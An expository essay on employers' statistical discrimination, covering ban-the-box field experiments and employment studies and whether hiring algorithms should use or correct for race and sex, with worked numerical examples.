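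If employers use race to guess who has a criminal record, the racial gap should be small at firms that ask about convictions and larger at firms that don't. It should grow at firms that remove the question and stay the same at firms that never asked. An equally large gap at firms that ask would suggest that employers dislike Black applicants or hold beliefs about them unrelated to crime.

A wider racial gap in callbacks doesn't prove that Black applicants without criminal records have lost anything. Agan and Starr note that the gap can also widen because employers assume that white applicants with records have none. If callbacks rise from 90 to 100 for white applicants and stay at 70 for Black applicants, the gap grows by ten and nobody is worse off. To show that ban the box harms Black applicants without records, a study has to find that their own callbacks fell.

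Doleac and Hansen cite surveys in which employers were most worried about people who had recently left prison, and these are disproportionately young Black and Hispanic men without degrees. Employers who are guessing at records would therefore be likely to turn away young men from these groups and perhaps hire more of the older ones. Employers who dislike Black workers would have no reason to distinguish by age, so if older Black men lost as much as younger ones, this would count against the theory that employers are guessing at records.

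The harm should also be worse when jobs are scarce, since employers can then fill positions while ignoring a whole group, and milder where that group makes up most of the local applicants. It should increase with the cost of finding out whether an applicant has a record. New York City makes employers wait until a conditional offer to ask, and New Jersey only until after the first interview, so the theory predicts more guessing in New York City, other things being equal.

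Besides race, clues to a criminal record include gaps in employment and the GED, a high-school equivalency certificate that some people earn in prison. An employer carefully estimating the chance of a record would use these too. Agan and Starr gave some of their fictitious applicants one or the other and found that neither significantly affected callbacks. This counts against the idea that employers make careful estimates from everything they can see, but it is consistent with employers relying on a crude stereotype about race.

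The theory also implies that giving employers more information through a new test should help a group if its members do better on the test than employers had assumed, even if they do worse than other groups. Researchers can check this using drug tests and personality tests, without any change in the law on criminal records.

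## The case for keeping the attribute and correcting for it

Some computer scientists, economists and lawyers would give a hiring model data on race or sex, at least during training. They point out that a firm can't correct for an effect it hasn't measured, and that removing these attributes may leave much of the effect in place.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes an early version of the argument. It calls leaving the attribute out "fairness through blindness" and argues that this fails because of *redundant encodings*, or proxies that reveal the attribute. For example, deleting a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile won't hide that he is gay, because an informal study found a way to guess this from his male friends' stated preferences. Such encodings can exist without anyone knowing about them, so a firm that deletes the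 sex column can't simply list the remaining traces of sex and delete those too.

### How much of a penalty survives

In a simple model, algebra gives the exact amount. Suppose a firm trains a ranker to predict the ratings that managers gave past employees. The rating y depends on years of experience, x, and on sex, a, which is 1 for women and 0 for men:

y = βx + γa

β is what a year of experience adds to the rating, and γ is the direct effect of being a woman, for a given level of experience. A negative γ is a penalty. The model also includes a constant and random noise, which don't affect the argument.

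If the firm deletes a, the ranker fits the best line it can through x alone. Experience carries some information about sex, so the line absorbs part of the penalty. Let δ be the slope of a on x, meaning the change in the probability that an applicant is a woman with each extra year of experience. The weight on x then becomes

β + γδ.

Economists call the extra term omitted-variable bias. The blind ranker gives the same scores as a ranker that estimates each applicant's sex from their experience and applies the penalty in proportion to that estimate.

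Let D be women's average experience minus men's. The gap between the groups' average scores is (β + γδ)D, or βD + γδD. Here δD is the average guess for women minus the average guess for men. For a yes-or-no attribute, that difference always equals R², the share of the variation in a that x explains. So

gap with the attribute used = βD + γ
gap with the attribute dropped = βD + γR².

The direct penalty persists in proportion to how well the remaining features predict sex. This also holds for a linear model with many features, if βD is the sum of their separate contributions and R² measures how well they jointly predict a.

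Suppose the firm has equal numbers of men and women. Men average 6 years of experience and women average 4, with a variance of 4 within each group. Each year of experience raises the rating by 2 points, and being a woman lowers it by 3, so β = 2 and γ = −3. The variance of experience across everyone is 5 and its covariance with sex is −0.5, so δ = −0.5/5 = −0.1. D is −2, so R² = 0.2, and the blind ranker's weight on experience is 2.3.

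| Ranker | Score | Average man | Average woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | 2x − 3a | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Sex dropped | 2.3x − 3 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Effect of sex removed | 2x − 1.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 4 |

Dropping the column removes 2.4 points of the 3-point penalty because experience is a weak clue to sex. Suppose the résumés also mention colleges and sports teams, which have no effect on ratings but raise the R² for predicting sex to 0.8. The gap is then 4 + 3 × 0.8 = 6.4, and the ranker marks applicants down for teams that have nothing to do with the job.

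The remaining penalty also falls on some men. Because short careers are more common among women, the blind ranker gives a man with two years of experience a score of 1.6, compared with 2.5 once the effect of sex is removed. It gives a woman with ten years 20 instead of 18.5.

Dropping the attribute changes nothing in two cases. If γ is 0, sex has no effect beyond the other features, so the blind and aware rankers give identical scores. If R² is 1, the other features identify every applicant's sex, so the blind ranker reproduces the full gap of 7. Dropping the attribute removes the whole penalty only if the other features carry no information about sex. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, consider that unrealistic for race because nearly every input that algorithms use is correlated with it. They call γ the direct effect of race and the extra weight on other features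 its proxy effect.

The extra weight is hard to spot by inspecting the blind ranker. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of a model that influences the output and is associated with the protected attribute. By that definition, the whole 2.3x term is a proxy, including the 2x that reflects what experience adds. The firm needs data on sex to separate that 2x from the extra 0.3x.

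Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing the formula. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones in the training data, trained models without the protected attribute, and tested them on unaltered data. One dataset recorded who earned over $50,000, and its other features identified sex well. The model trained on the original data was 8 percentage points better at identifying high-earning men than high-earning women. Relabeling 20 percent of the high-earning women as low earners raised that difference to 21 points. In an employment dataset whose features were poor clues to race, the same change left the racial difference at 5 points. Relabeling every employed person in the disadvantaged group raised it only to 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

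Neither dataset is about hiring, but the pattern matches the algebra's prediction. Ceccon and colleagues also found that false labels did less harm after they deleted the features most closely tied to the attribute. That supports removing proxies as well as the attribute, though doing so usually reduces accuracy.

### Scoring everyone at the average

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep a feature such as experience without the part of its weight that stands in for sex. The firm first trains the model with sex included. The sex column, a, accounts for the 3-point penalty, so the weight on experience, x, stays at 2. The firm then scores each applicant on their own experience but sets a to its average, 0.5 here, for everyone, so each score is 2x − 1.5.

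Two applicants with the same experience get the same score, whatever their sex. The firm needs to know the sex of the people in its training data, but not of the applicants it scores.

The method reduces accuracy somewhat. Apart from random noise, the aware ranker predicts the ratings perfectly, while the average squared error is 1.8 for the blind ranker and 2.25 for the corrected one. The blind ranker does slightly better than the corrected one only because it partly infers sex. If the 3 points came from managers' prejudice, the blind ranker is more accurate because it partly predicts that prejudice.

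Pope and Sydnor were mainly arguing against a different option, banning contentious variables outright. If the firm dropped both sex and experience, because experience is a proxy for sex, its average squared error would be 28.25. They tested their method on data from a government program that predicts which unemployed workers will need help finding a job, and it kept more accuracy than such a ban.

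Yang and Dobbie recommend the same procedure for the algorithms that help judges decide whom to detain before trial. They also propose training the model on white defendants only and then applying it to everyone. In the ratings example, that means training on men, which gives experience a weight of 2 and leaves no penalty in the model. In their New York City data, both methods would have detained substantially fewer Black defendants than commonly used algorithms, which leave race out.

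Ceccon and colleagues offer some support for training on one group. After they falsified 20 percent of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes, leaving that group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Either method leaves a gap of 4, which comes entirely from men's extra two years of experience. In *The Input Fallacy*, which is about credit, Gillis (2022) distinguishes "biased world" inputs, which reflect earlier disadvantage, from "biased measurement" inputs, which describe the person inaccurately. A woman's income, for example, is a biased-world input if it is low because employers discriminated against her. If earlier employers turned women away, the two missing years are also a biased-world input, and Pope and Sydnor's correction does not remove the gap they cause.

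### When a feature means different things in different groups

A model that uses the attribute without any correction is sometimes better for the disadvantaged group than one that ignores it. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) repeats an example from Dwork and colleagues in which the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who ignores group membership and recruits from finance gets the majority's most talented people and the minority's least talented.

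Career breaks could work in a similar way. Suppose a firm has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have had a break. The women mostly took parental leave and the men mostly lost their jobs. Men with a break would earn an average rating of 5, while women with a break and applicants without one would average 10. The firm calls back anyone with a predicted rating of at least 9.5.

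The 40 women with a career break average 10, and the ten men with one average 5. A model that is blind to sex treats them as one group, whose average is (40 × 10 + 10 × 5)/50 = 9, and rejects all 50. The firm calls back 90 men and 60 women. A model that uses sex rejects only the ten men, so the firm calls back 90 men and 100 women, and the people it calls are just as good on average. Blinding the model therefore denies 40 women callbacks without benefiting the firm. *Big Data and Discrimination* similarly finds that, for loans, forbidding inputs can increase the difference between what groups pay.

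Scoring everyone at the average doesn't help these women. A break would then count as the average of what it means for a man and for a woman, (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5. That is below the blind model's 9, so the firm would still reject them. People who want to keep the attribute therefore have to choose between giving identical résumés identical scores and making the best prediction for each person. Making the best prediction helps women in this example, but it wouldn't if women's breaks predicted poor ratings and men's didn't. In the earlier example, the aware ranker without a correction was the worst of the three for women.

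### Separating the prediction from the decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that someone who wants fairer results should keep the best prediction and change how the employer or college uses it, for instance by setting different pass marks for different groups. Using data on college admissions, they found that including race in the prediction could improve both the academic quality of the students admitted and the share who were Black.

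*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a large, hypothetical government agency that predicts applicants' performance from past reviews and wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group. The agency has no reason to leave useful information out of its model, because doing so only makes its ranking within each group less accurate. It can instead lower the pass mark for the disadvantaged group and hire that group's best candidates.

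Suppose the firm in the ratings example uses the aware ranker and believes that prejudice explains the whole 3-point penalty. It can set the pass mark at 9 for men and 6 for women, so that both groups need 4.5 years of experience. A single pass mark of 7.5 on Pope and Sydnor's corrected score would select the same people. The two approaches differ only when the attribute changes what other features mean, as it does with career breaks.

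Another option is to build a formal definition of fairness, such as equal error rates, into the model. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* warns that this can hurt the people it is supposed to help. In its college admissions example, following popular definitions of fairness produces a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than one chosen by a policy aimed directly at diversity and preparation.

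Gillis makes the corresponding argument about regulation. She uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that a lender's algorithm won't discriminate if the law controls what goes into it. She proposes that regulators run the algorithm on a set of borrowers and compare the prices it gives to different groups. Someone has to know the borrowers' race to do this, but the lender's model need not use it, just as a hiring firm can use separate records of applicants' sex to test a model that ranks them without that information.

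### Treating applicants differently by group

The obvious objection to separate pass marks is that they judge people by race or sex. With the marks above, a woman who scores 6 gets a callback and a man who scores 8 does not. Wu and colleagues discuss critics who see "latent affirmative action" in any rule that demands parity between groups. Chief Justice Roberts's principle that the law should eliminate all racial discrimination would rule out separate pass marks by race, and US law already restricts separate pass marks in hiring.

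Whether the lower pass mark for women wrongs the man depends on why 3 points are deducted from women's scores. The woman who scores 6 has 4.5 years of experience, and the man who scores 8 has 4. If managers marked women down out of prejudice, she is the better candidate, and a single pass mark on the aware scores would be unfair to her. If the deduction reflects a real difference in job performance, he would be the better employee, and the lower mark is a preference for women.

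Pope and Sydnor's correction is less open to this objection, because changing an applicant's sex doesn't change the score. Yang and Dobbie argue for this reason that their methods are consistent with constitutional equal protection, even though they use race in training. They acknowledge that many legal scholars disagree, including some who think that considering membership in a protected class is a legal harm in itself. But someone who objects to judging applicants by race should probably prefer the corrected ranker to the blind one, since the blind one's weights partly act as a proxy for race.

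Dwork and colleagues propose a different rule for treating people alike, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a job should have similar chances of getting it. A *metric* gives the distance between any two applicants, from 0 to 1, and their chances of a callback may differ by no more than that distance. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60 percent chance, the other must have a chance between 50 and 70 percent. The metric can use group membership, so a woman returning from parental leave could be at distance 0 from a man with an unbroken career.

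Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization could publicly set the distances between applicants, but they admit that finding a justified metric is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They also explain that equal callback rates aren't enough, because a firm could call back the best men and a random selection of women, then cite the women's poor results as a reason to hire fewer of them.

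A firm might instead want to close the whole gap, including the 4 points due to experience. It can do this by adding 4 to every woman's corrected score if it knows each applicant's sex. For firms without that information, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that the most accurate model whose scores don't depend on group has to infer the attribute implicitly from the other features. They also show that guessing each person's group and then applying the usual correction generally fails to equalize the scores. A firm forbidden to use sex when scoring applicants can therefore still rely on it indirectly, even when its aim is equality.

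### Employers who want to discriminate

A prejudiced employer could use the attribute to turn women away and say that the decision was based on the screening model. In Rambachan and colleagues' model of regulation, when employers can keep their methods secret, the best policy is to restrict which features employers may use, much as existing discrimination law does. More features allow better predictions, but they also give prejudiced employers more ways to screen people out.

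Their conclusion changes if the regulator can see the data, the training procedure and the rule that turns scores into decisions. The regulator can then work out which features predict performance and require prejudiced firms to make the same choices as other firms. In their model, the regulator should allow any predictive feature, and discrimination falls to zero. This result assumes that people with the same observed characteristics are equally productive on average, whatever their group. It also requires far more disclosure than a rejected applicant could expect to get.

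Kim and Eisler (2026) similarly see algorithms as easier to investigate than people, since an investigator can rerun an algorithm under controlled conditions and measure its bias. They call this a minority view, because most scholars think algorithms make civil rights law harder to enforce.

### Prejudice in the ratings

Rambachan and colleagues argue that the agency can keep the model even if the ratings are biased. As long as the ratings carry some information about performance, the agency can use them to rank people within each group and adjust the pass marks for the bias it believes is there. But it can't determine from the data how large that bias is. The 3-point penalty might be prejudice, or it might reflect a qualification that the men had but the file doesn't record. An agency that attributes half of the penalty to prejudice would lower the women's pass mark by 1.5 points instead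 of 3.

Prejudice can also attach to something associated with sex rather than to sex itself. Suppose managers mark down everyone who has worked part time, although part-timers do the job just as well. Men who worked part time get the same penalty, so γ is 0 and the model has no effect of sex to remove. The penalty still falls mostly on women, because more of them work part time. The blind, aware and corrected rankers would all give the same unfair scores.

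A ranking within a group is also unreliable if managers treat its members differently. If managers mark down mothers but not other women, lowering the pass mark for all women helps women without children first, even though they were not marked down.

Gillis mentions a further problem. A firm sees outcomes only for the people it selected, so it has no ratings for the women it turned away. If managers hired women only if they deserved ratings 3 points higher than men with the same experience, and then marked them down by 3, the two prejudices would cancel out in the data. The estimate of γ would be 0, and a regulator with the complete file would find that men and women with equal experience got equal ratings.

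## Did hiding criminal records widen the racial gap in callbacks?

Agan and Starr ran an experiment to test whether employers start relying on race when they can't see criminal records. At stores in New Jersey and New York City that had to remove the question about criminal records from their application forms, white applicants' lead over Black applicants in callbacks grew about sixfold. It is less clear from the experiment who lost callbacks and why.

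### How the experiment worked

New Jersey's law took effect on March 1, 2015, and New York City's on October 27. Both covered private employers. Agan and Starr had research assistants apply online for entry-level jobs before and after each law. The assistants sent the first applications in the month before the law in New Jersey and between June and August in New York City, and they began the second round one to two months after each law took effect. Most of the jobs were at chain restaurants and shops, which nearly always use application forms and hire many people with little experience.

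Every fictitious applicant was a man of about 21 or 22 with two previous jobs. Each store received applications in pairs, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name, sent some time apart. A store that was hiring in both periods usually got four applications.

The names came from New Jersey birth records, in which 97 percent of the people whose first and last names were both on the list of Black names were Black. Because names can also suggest social class, Agan and Starr used only white names of people whose mothers had less education than white mothers typically have.

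A computer program assigned the other details at random. Half the applicants had a conviction for a minor felony, either a property crime such as shoplifting or a drug crime such as possession. Half had a GED instead of a regular diploma, and half had a one-year gap between jobs. A callback was a voicemail or email within eight weeks asking the applicant to get in touch. Of the 14,640 applications in the analysis, 11.7 percent received a callback.

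Agan and Starr couldn't randomize which applications had the box asking about criminal records. Before the laws, about 37 percent of the applications had it, well below the common estimates of 70 to 80 percent. In *The Effect of Criminal Records on Access to Employment*, Agan and Starr (2017) suggest that national chains may have dropped the question because complying with a growing list of local laws was a nuisance. After the laws, fewer than 4 percent of applications asked. A third of the sample therefore went to stores that removed the box, and nearly all the rest went to stores that never had it, which served as the control.

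### What a record cost at stores that asked

Before the laws, stores with the box called back 13.6 percent of applicants without a conviction and 8.5 percent of those with one. Applicants without a conviction were 60 percent more likely to be called back, or 63 percent after statistical adjustment.

Agan and Starr found that a conviction halved the callback rate in restaurants, from 14.1 to 6.9 percent, and cut it from 12.7 to 8.7 percent in retail. They had expected employers to worry more about theft than about drugs, but the two kinds of conviction had the same effect on callbacks. A conviction lowered the callback rate by 5.7 percentage points for white applicants and 4.5 points for Black applicants, a difference that could be due to chance. Pager's Milwaukee experiment had suggested that a record hurt Black men more.

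This supports the campaigners' premise that the question keeps people with records from getting callbacks. The penalty is also a fair measure of how much a clean record helped applicants who could show it, which was about five more callbacks per hundred applications.

Stores that asked about criminal records called back 11.1 percent of white applicants and 10.9 percent of Black applicants. At those stores, Black men without a record did much better than white men with one, the reverse of Pager's result. Stores that didn't ask called back 12.5 percent of white applicants and 9.4 percent of Black applicants. Economists who think employers use race to guess at records would predict this wider gap. But the chains chose whether to ask, so they may have differed in other ways too.

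### The white advantage before and after the laws

To deal with that problem, Agan and Starr compared how the racial gap changed at the two kinds of store. The table gives the raw figures from their June 2016 working paper. Each entry is the white callback rate minus the Black callback rate, in percentage points.

| | Stores that removed the box | Other stores |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 0.8 | 2.7 |
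| After the law | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Change | +3.2 | −0.5 |

Economists call this calculation a *triple difference* because it has three subtractions. Subtracting the Black rate from the white rate gives the racial gap for each kind of store in each period. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one removes the effect of anything lasting about the stores, such as a chain's managers always favoring white applicants. Subtracting the change at the other stores removes the effect of anything that changed the gap at all stores, such as the season. The estimated effect of removing the box is therefore 3.2 − (−0.5) = 3.7 points. The paper's text gives the first gap as 0.7 in one place, but the table's 0.8 fits the arithmetic.

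A change of 3.7 points is large when only about one application in ten gets a callback. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) reports that white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43 percent more after it. The second figure was 45 percent in the 2016 working paper.

The 43 percent figure comes from the stores that removed the box, where white applicants' callback rate after the ban was 4.4 points above the Black rate of 10.4 percent. The 45 percent figure also accounts for the change at the other stores. Both use only stores that received a full set of four applications. Across all the stores that removed the box, the raw white lead after the ban was 36 percent. The percentages are sensitive to such choices because callback rates are low, so the change in points is the better guide.

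### Who gained and who lost

The published callback rates, which Autor reproduces in his slides, separate the four kinds of applicant at stores that removed the box.

| Applicant | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with a record | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Black, without a record | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White, with a record | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| White, without a record | 14.1% | 14.8% |

After the ban, the stores couldn't tell which applicants had records, so each race had a single callback rate. The rate fell 3.1 percentage points for Black men without records. It rose 6.1 points for white men with records, far more than for any other group, and did not fall for white men without records.

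Callbacks also rose by about 1.5 percentage points for both races over the same months at stores the laws didn't affect. After adjusting for that rise, the callback rate fell by about two points for Black applicants as a whole and rose by about two points for white applicants. Without the adjustment, the rate for Black applicants fell only from 10.7 to 10.4 percent. The rate for Black men with records rose by 2.3 points, but most of that matches the general rise, so hiding their records may have helped them little.

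The published estimate of the fall in callbacks for Black applicants is 1.9 points with a standard error of 2.3, so it could easily be zero. The widening of the gap is better established than this loss. Agan and Starr acknowledge that their sample was too small to separate the two fully, because that would require a fourth difference, between applicants with and without records.

The gap could have widened in two ways. Employers who can't see records may assume that Black applicants have them and white applicants don't. Or some employers may reject a weak candidate for either being Black or having a record. When records are hidden, these employers start calling weak white candidates with records but still reject weak Black candidates, so the gap widens even though Black men get no fewer calls from them.

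The second explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the change. Before the ban, white men with clean records led Black men with clean records by only 0.7 points, and the gap would have been larger if many stores had behaved that way. Stores that favored Black applicants could have hidden a larger effect, but the simpler explanation is that employers began to guess who had a record.

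The fictitious applicants were split evenly between people with and without records, but real applicants aren't. Agan and Starr therefore weighted their callback changes by the actual conviction rates of young men without college degrees. The racial gap in callbacks still widened by about three percentage points.

### What employers seem to have believed

In the published article, Agan and Starr conclude that employers were probably relying on "exaggerated impressions" of racial differences in felony convictions. National conviction rates are a poor guide here because all the applicants were young men who hadn't been to college, and racial differences in convictions are much smaller among such men.

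Agan and Starr took their conviction rates from a national survey that has followed a group of young Americans since 1997. Among men without college degrees, 29.4 percent of Black men and 24.7 percent of white men had a conviction between the ages of 18 and 25. NELP's *Ban-the-Box “Statistical Discrimination” Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions* cites a 2017 draft of the article, in which 18.5 percent of Black men and 15.7 percent of white men had a conviction by age 22. That difference nearly disappeared after controlling for education. Yet according to the draft, employers were acting as if more than half of young Black applicants had a felony conviction.

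A rough calculation from the published callback rates gives a similar answer. Before the ban, stores called back 13.4 percent of Black applicants without records and 8.0 percent of those with them. If stores can't tell the two groups apart, their callback rate should fall between those figures, closer to 8.0 the more applicants they assume have records. After the ban, the rate was 10.3 percent, which is 57 percent of the way from 13.4 to 8.0, so stores were treating Black applicants as if 57 percent had records. They called back white applicants slightly more often than they had called back white men without records, as if none had a record.

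If the stores had used the true shares of 18.5 and 15.7 percent, they would have called back about 12.4 percent of Black applicants and 13.3 percent of white applicants, a gap of less than one point. By this estimate, accurate guessing can't explain a gap of more than four points.

The 57 percent figure is unreliable, though. A one-point error in the callback rate after the ban would change it by nearly 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 1.5-point rise at other stores raises the implied share to about 85 percent for Black applicants and 15 percent for white ones. The method also assumes that stores use race only to guess whether an applicant has a record.

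In the same national survey, 43 percent of young men with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18 percent of those with a regular diploma. A GED is a much stronger clue to a criminal record than race is, and employers may lawfully use it. An employer trying to avoid people with records should therefore have started rejecting GED holders after the ban. Published estimates of this change range from 0.2 to 1.2 points, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. The working paper's estimate for the employment gap was about 2.5 points in the expected direction, but it was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

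This makes it hard to believe that employers were weighing all the evidence correctly. It doesn't prove they were using race carelessly, though, because they may not know that many people earn a GED in prison.

### How firm the result is

The evidence that the gap widened is good but not overwhelming. In the working paper, most of the main estimates had a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that if the laws had no effect, chance would produce a change at least this large about 4 percent of the time. Under other reasonable choices about which stores to include, the p-value ranged from 0.04 to 0.06. The three published triple-difference estimates are between 3.5 and 4.0 percentage points, and two of them are significant only at the 10 percent level. A before-and-after comparison of only the stores that removed the box gives p-values of 0.01 to 0.03, but it has no control group.

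The evidence is also limited because only 4,793 of the 15,000 applications went to stores that removed the box, and those stores belonged to 71 chains. Stores in a chain often raise or cut their hiring together, so a few unusual chains could affect the result. With about 1,200 applications for each race in each period, a change of 3.2 points amounts to roughly 40 callbacks.

Splitting the sample by place leaves too little data to say much. The estimated effect was 4.6 points in New Jersey and 2.7 in New York City, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Relative to each place's callback rate, the estimates are about the same, although the theory predicts that employers will guess more in New York City, where they must wait longer to check records.

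The triple difference assumes that without the laws, the racial gap would have changed equally at both kinds of store. Researchers usually check this by looking for similar trends in earlier years, but Agan and Starr had only one wave of applications before each law. They argue that the assumption is plausible because national headquarters usually decide whether a form has the box, while local managers decide whom to call. Seasonal changes are also unlikely to explain the result, since the applications before and after the law were sent in winter and early summer in New Jersey, but in summer and winter in New York.

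The laws could also have changed the competition the fictitious applicants faced, by drawing more people with records to stores that dropped the box. But this would explain the result only if it hurt Black applicants more than white ones. The laws also stopped the control stores from asking about records in interviews. If that led those stores to guess from race who had a record, the estimate is too low.

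The gap at stores that removed the box rose to 4.0 points, while stores that had never asked had a gap of only 2.2 points at the time. If hiding records were the only cause, the two gaps should have been similar. Perhaps chains that ask about records care more about them, and so try harder to guess them when they can't see them.

The experiment also covered only young Black and white men seeking entry-level work, and those with records had a single nonviolent felony and no prison term. Results might differ for Hispanic men and for women of any race. Only about half of Black children in the birth records had a distinctively Black first name, so real applications may signal race less clearly than the experiment's did, though an address or high school can also reveal it.

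Across the whole experiment, white applicants got 37 percent more callbacks than Black applicants in New Jersey but only 8 percent more in New York City. Differences between neighborhoods explained little of that contrast, although white applicants' advantage was larger in whiter areas. Agan and Starr estimate that white applicants led by 3.2 percentage points in neighborhoods with no Black residents and trailed by 2.8 points in entirely Black neighborhoods. The median store was in a neighborhood that was 5 percent Black. Employers in another city could respond quite differently to the same law.

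The experiment also stops at the callback, so studies of employment have to settle whether the laws altered who got work.

### NELP's objections

Emsellem and Avery blame entrenched racism for the lower hiring of Black applicants, and deny that the experiment shows ban-the-box laws are responsible. NELP adds that discrimination existed long before these laws, citing Pager's finding that white men with records got more callbacks than Black men without them. It also points out that people with records got more callbacks in the experiment, which is what the laws were meant to achieve.

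The last point is correct, although white men got most of the gain. The argument from earlier discrimination is weaker, because it would explain only a racial gap that existed before the ban. At the stores that removed the box, the gap in callbacks was under one percentage point while employers could see records and over four points once they couldn't. Employers who switch from using records to using race are breaking the law, and NELP is right to hold them responsible, but the ban prompted the switch.

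NELP also argues that employers don't need to guess who has a record, because the laws only delay the background check. But employers that wait for the check spend time and money interviewing applicants whom it will rule out.

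## Did hiding criminal records change who was employed?

To measure effects on employment, researchers have to compare real people before and after ban-the-box laws, because fictitious applicants can't be hired. The best-known study of this kind found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men, but later work has made that finding doubtful. Most studies that follow people with criminal records find that the laws did little for them.

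### The finding that Black men lost jobs

Doleac and Hansen used 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. They counted a man as employed if he had done any paid work in the previous week, and focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. The survey has no data on criminal records, so their estimates combine any gains for men with records and any losses for men without them.

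Doleac and Hansen used *difference-in-differences*, which is like Agan and Starr's triple difference with one fewer subtraction. They took the change in employment in places that adopted a law and subtracted the change elsewhere over the same months. They also accounted for each metropolitan area's own trend, regional shocks such as the housing crash, and each man's age and education.

"The Unintended Consequences of 'Ban the Box'" found that ban-the-box laws, which delay employers' questions about criminal records, reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1 percent. Employment among comparable Hispanic men fell by 2.3 points, a result that was only marginally significant. Employment among comparable white men hardly changed.

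Several details fit the theory that employers guess at records from race. Employment rose by 2.8 percentage points among Black men aged 35 to 64 without degrees, which is hard to explain if employers simply disliked Black workers. The loss among young Black men seems to have come from unemployed men failing to find work rather than from men losing jobs. It was also larger when national unemployment was high, as the theory predicts.

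Black men's employment fell by 7 to 9 percent in the Northeast, Midwest and West, but by 2.3 percent in the South, where the Black share of the population is larger. The estimate for the South could be due to chance. Hispanic men's employment similarly fell very little in the West, where the Hispanic share of the population is larger. The theory predicts this pattern. When Doleac and Hansen tested directly whether the harm shrank as the minority share rose, the estimates pointed that way but were not statistically significant.

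Other results are harder to believe. Employment among young Black men without a high-school diploma or GED fell by 14.9 percentage points, or a third. For the whole group, the drop grew from 2.7 points in a law's first year to 8.4 in its fourth, although only places that adopted a law early contribute to the fourth-year figure.

Doleac and Hansen defend the size of their main estimate by pointing to turnover. They assume that 5.5 percent of workers leave these jobs each month and that the laws cut hiring of young Black men by 7 percent, and calculate that employment would fall by 5 percent within 14 months. They don't account for fewer people leaving once fewer are employed. With that included, the 5 percent fall takes about 22 months, and the total fall can never exceed 7 percent. A loss of 8.4 points is more than 12 percent of these men's employment, so hiring would have had to fall by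 more than 12 percent to cause it.

Most of the laws in these years covered only government jobs, and state and local governments employed about 5 percent of young men without degrees. Doleac and Hansen attribute between a quarter and a third of Black men's losses to public jobs, so the rest must have come from private employers, most of whom the laws didn't cover. They suggest that private firms copied the policy, or that people with records wasted time pursuing government jobs. Some firms, including Walmart and Target, stopped asking about criminal records on their applications. But a chain that changes its form nationwide affects cities with and without a law, so that change can't explain a difference between them.

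Crime data offer a rough check on the estimated job losses, because some men who lose work may turn to crime. Sabia, Mackay and colleagues (2018), in *Do Ban the Box Laws Increase Crime?*, found that the laws were associated with a 10 percent rise in property crimes for which police arrested Hispanic men. The published version, *The Unintended Effects of Ban-the-Box Laws on Crime* (2021), puts the rise in incidents at 16 percent. Sabia and colleagues found no such rise among Black men, whose estimated job losses were larger and lasted longer. They suggest that Black men relied more on food assistance after losing work. Even if that is true, the crime data give only weak support to the finding that Black men lost jobs.

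### A larger survey disagrees

Burton and Wasser re-examined the result in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) and found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. Correcting the errors left the CPS estimates about the same.

Burton and Wasser then ran the analysis on the American Community Survey (ACS), which is much larger than the Current Population Survey (CPS). They found no significant effect, and the difference between the ACS and CPS estimates was statistically significant. They found no evidence that differences in who was sampled, or in how the surveys weight people, explained the disagreement. Because the ACS is so much larger, it should have been better able to detect an employment loss of the size found in the CPS, so the lack of a significant effect there seriously weakens the original result.

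Doleac and Hansen had already defended their choice of survey in response to an early paper by other economists, who had used the ACS and found benefits. They pointed out that the ACS changed its employment question in 2008 and that its documentation strongly warns against comparing answers from before and after the change. When they used only ACS data from 2008 onward, they found a marginally significant loss of 1.3 points for young Black men. They added that the ACS data give only the year of each response, so it is unclear whether responses from the year a law took effect came before or after it.

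These are good reasons to expect a weaker result from the ACS. But the 1.3-point estimate is well under half of 3.4, and Doleac and Hansen got it before Burton and Wasser corrected the coding of the laws.

The CPS is also limited because it includes few young Black men. Doleac and Hansen had about 500,000 responses from young men without degrees, of which roughly 60,000 came from Black men. That is about 450 a month for the whole country, and the survey interviews the same person up to eight times. A few unusual cities could therefore strongly affect the estimates, although Doleac and Hansen found broadly similar results when they left out each state in turn.

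### What happened after 2014

Kaestner and Wang extended the CPS analysis to the end of 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. The table gives their estimates of the effect on employment, in percentage points, for Black men aged 25 to 34 without a four-year degree, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

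| Type of law | April 2004 – March 2014 | April 2014 – 2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ban-the-box law | −3.4 (1.9) | +2.5 (2.0) | −2.1 (1.3) |
| State government jobs only | −10.2 (2.5) | +0.3 (2.7) | −4.9 (1.7) |
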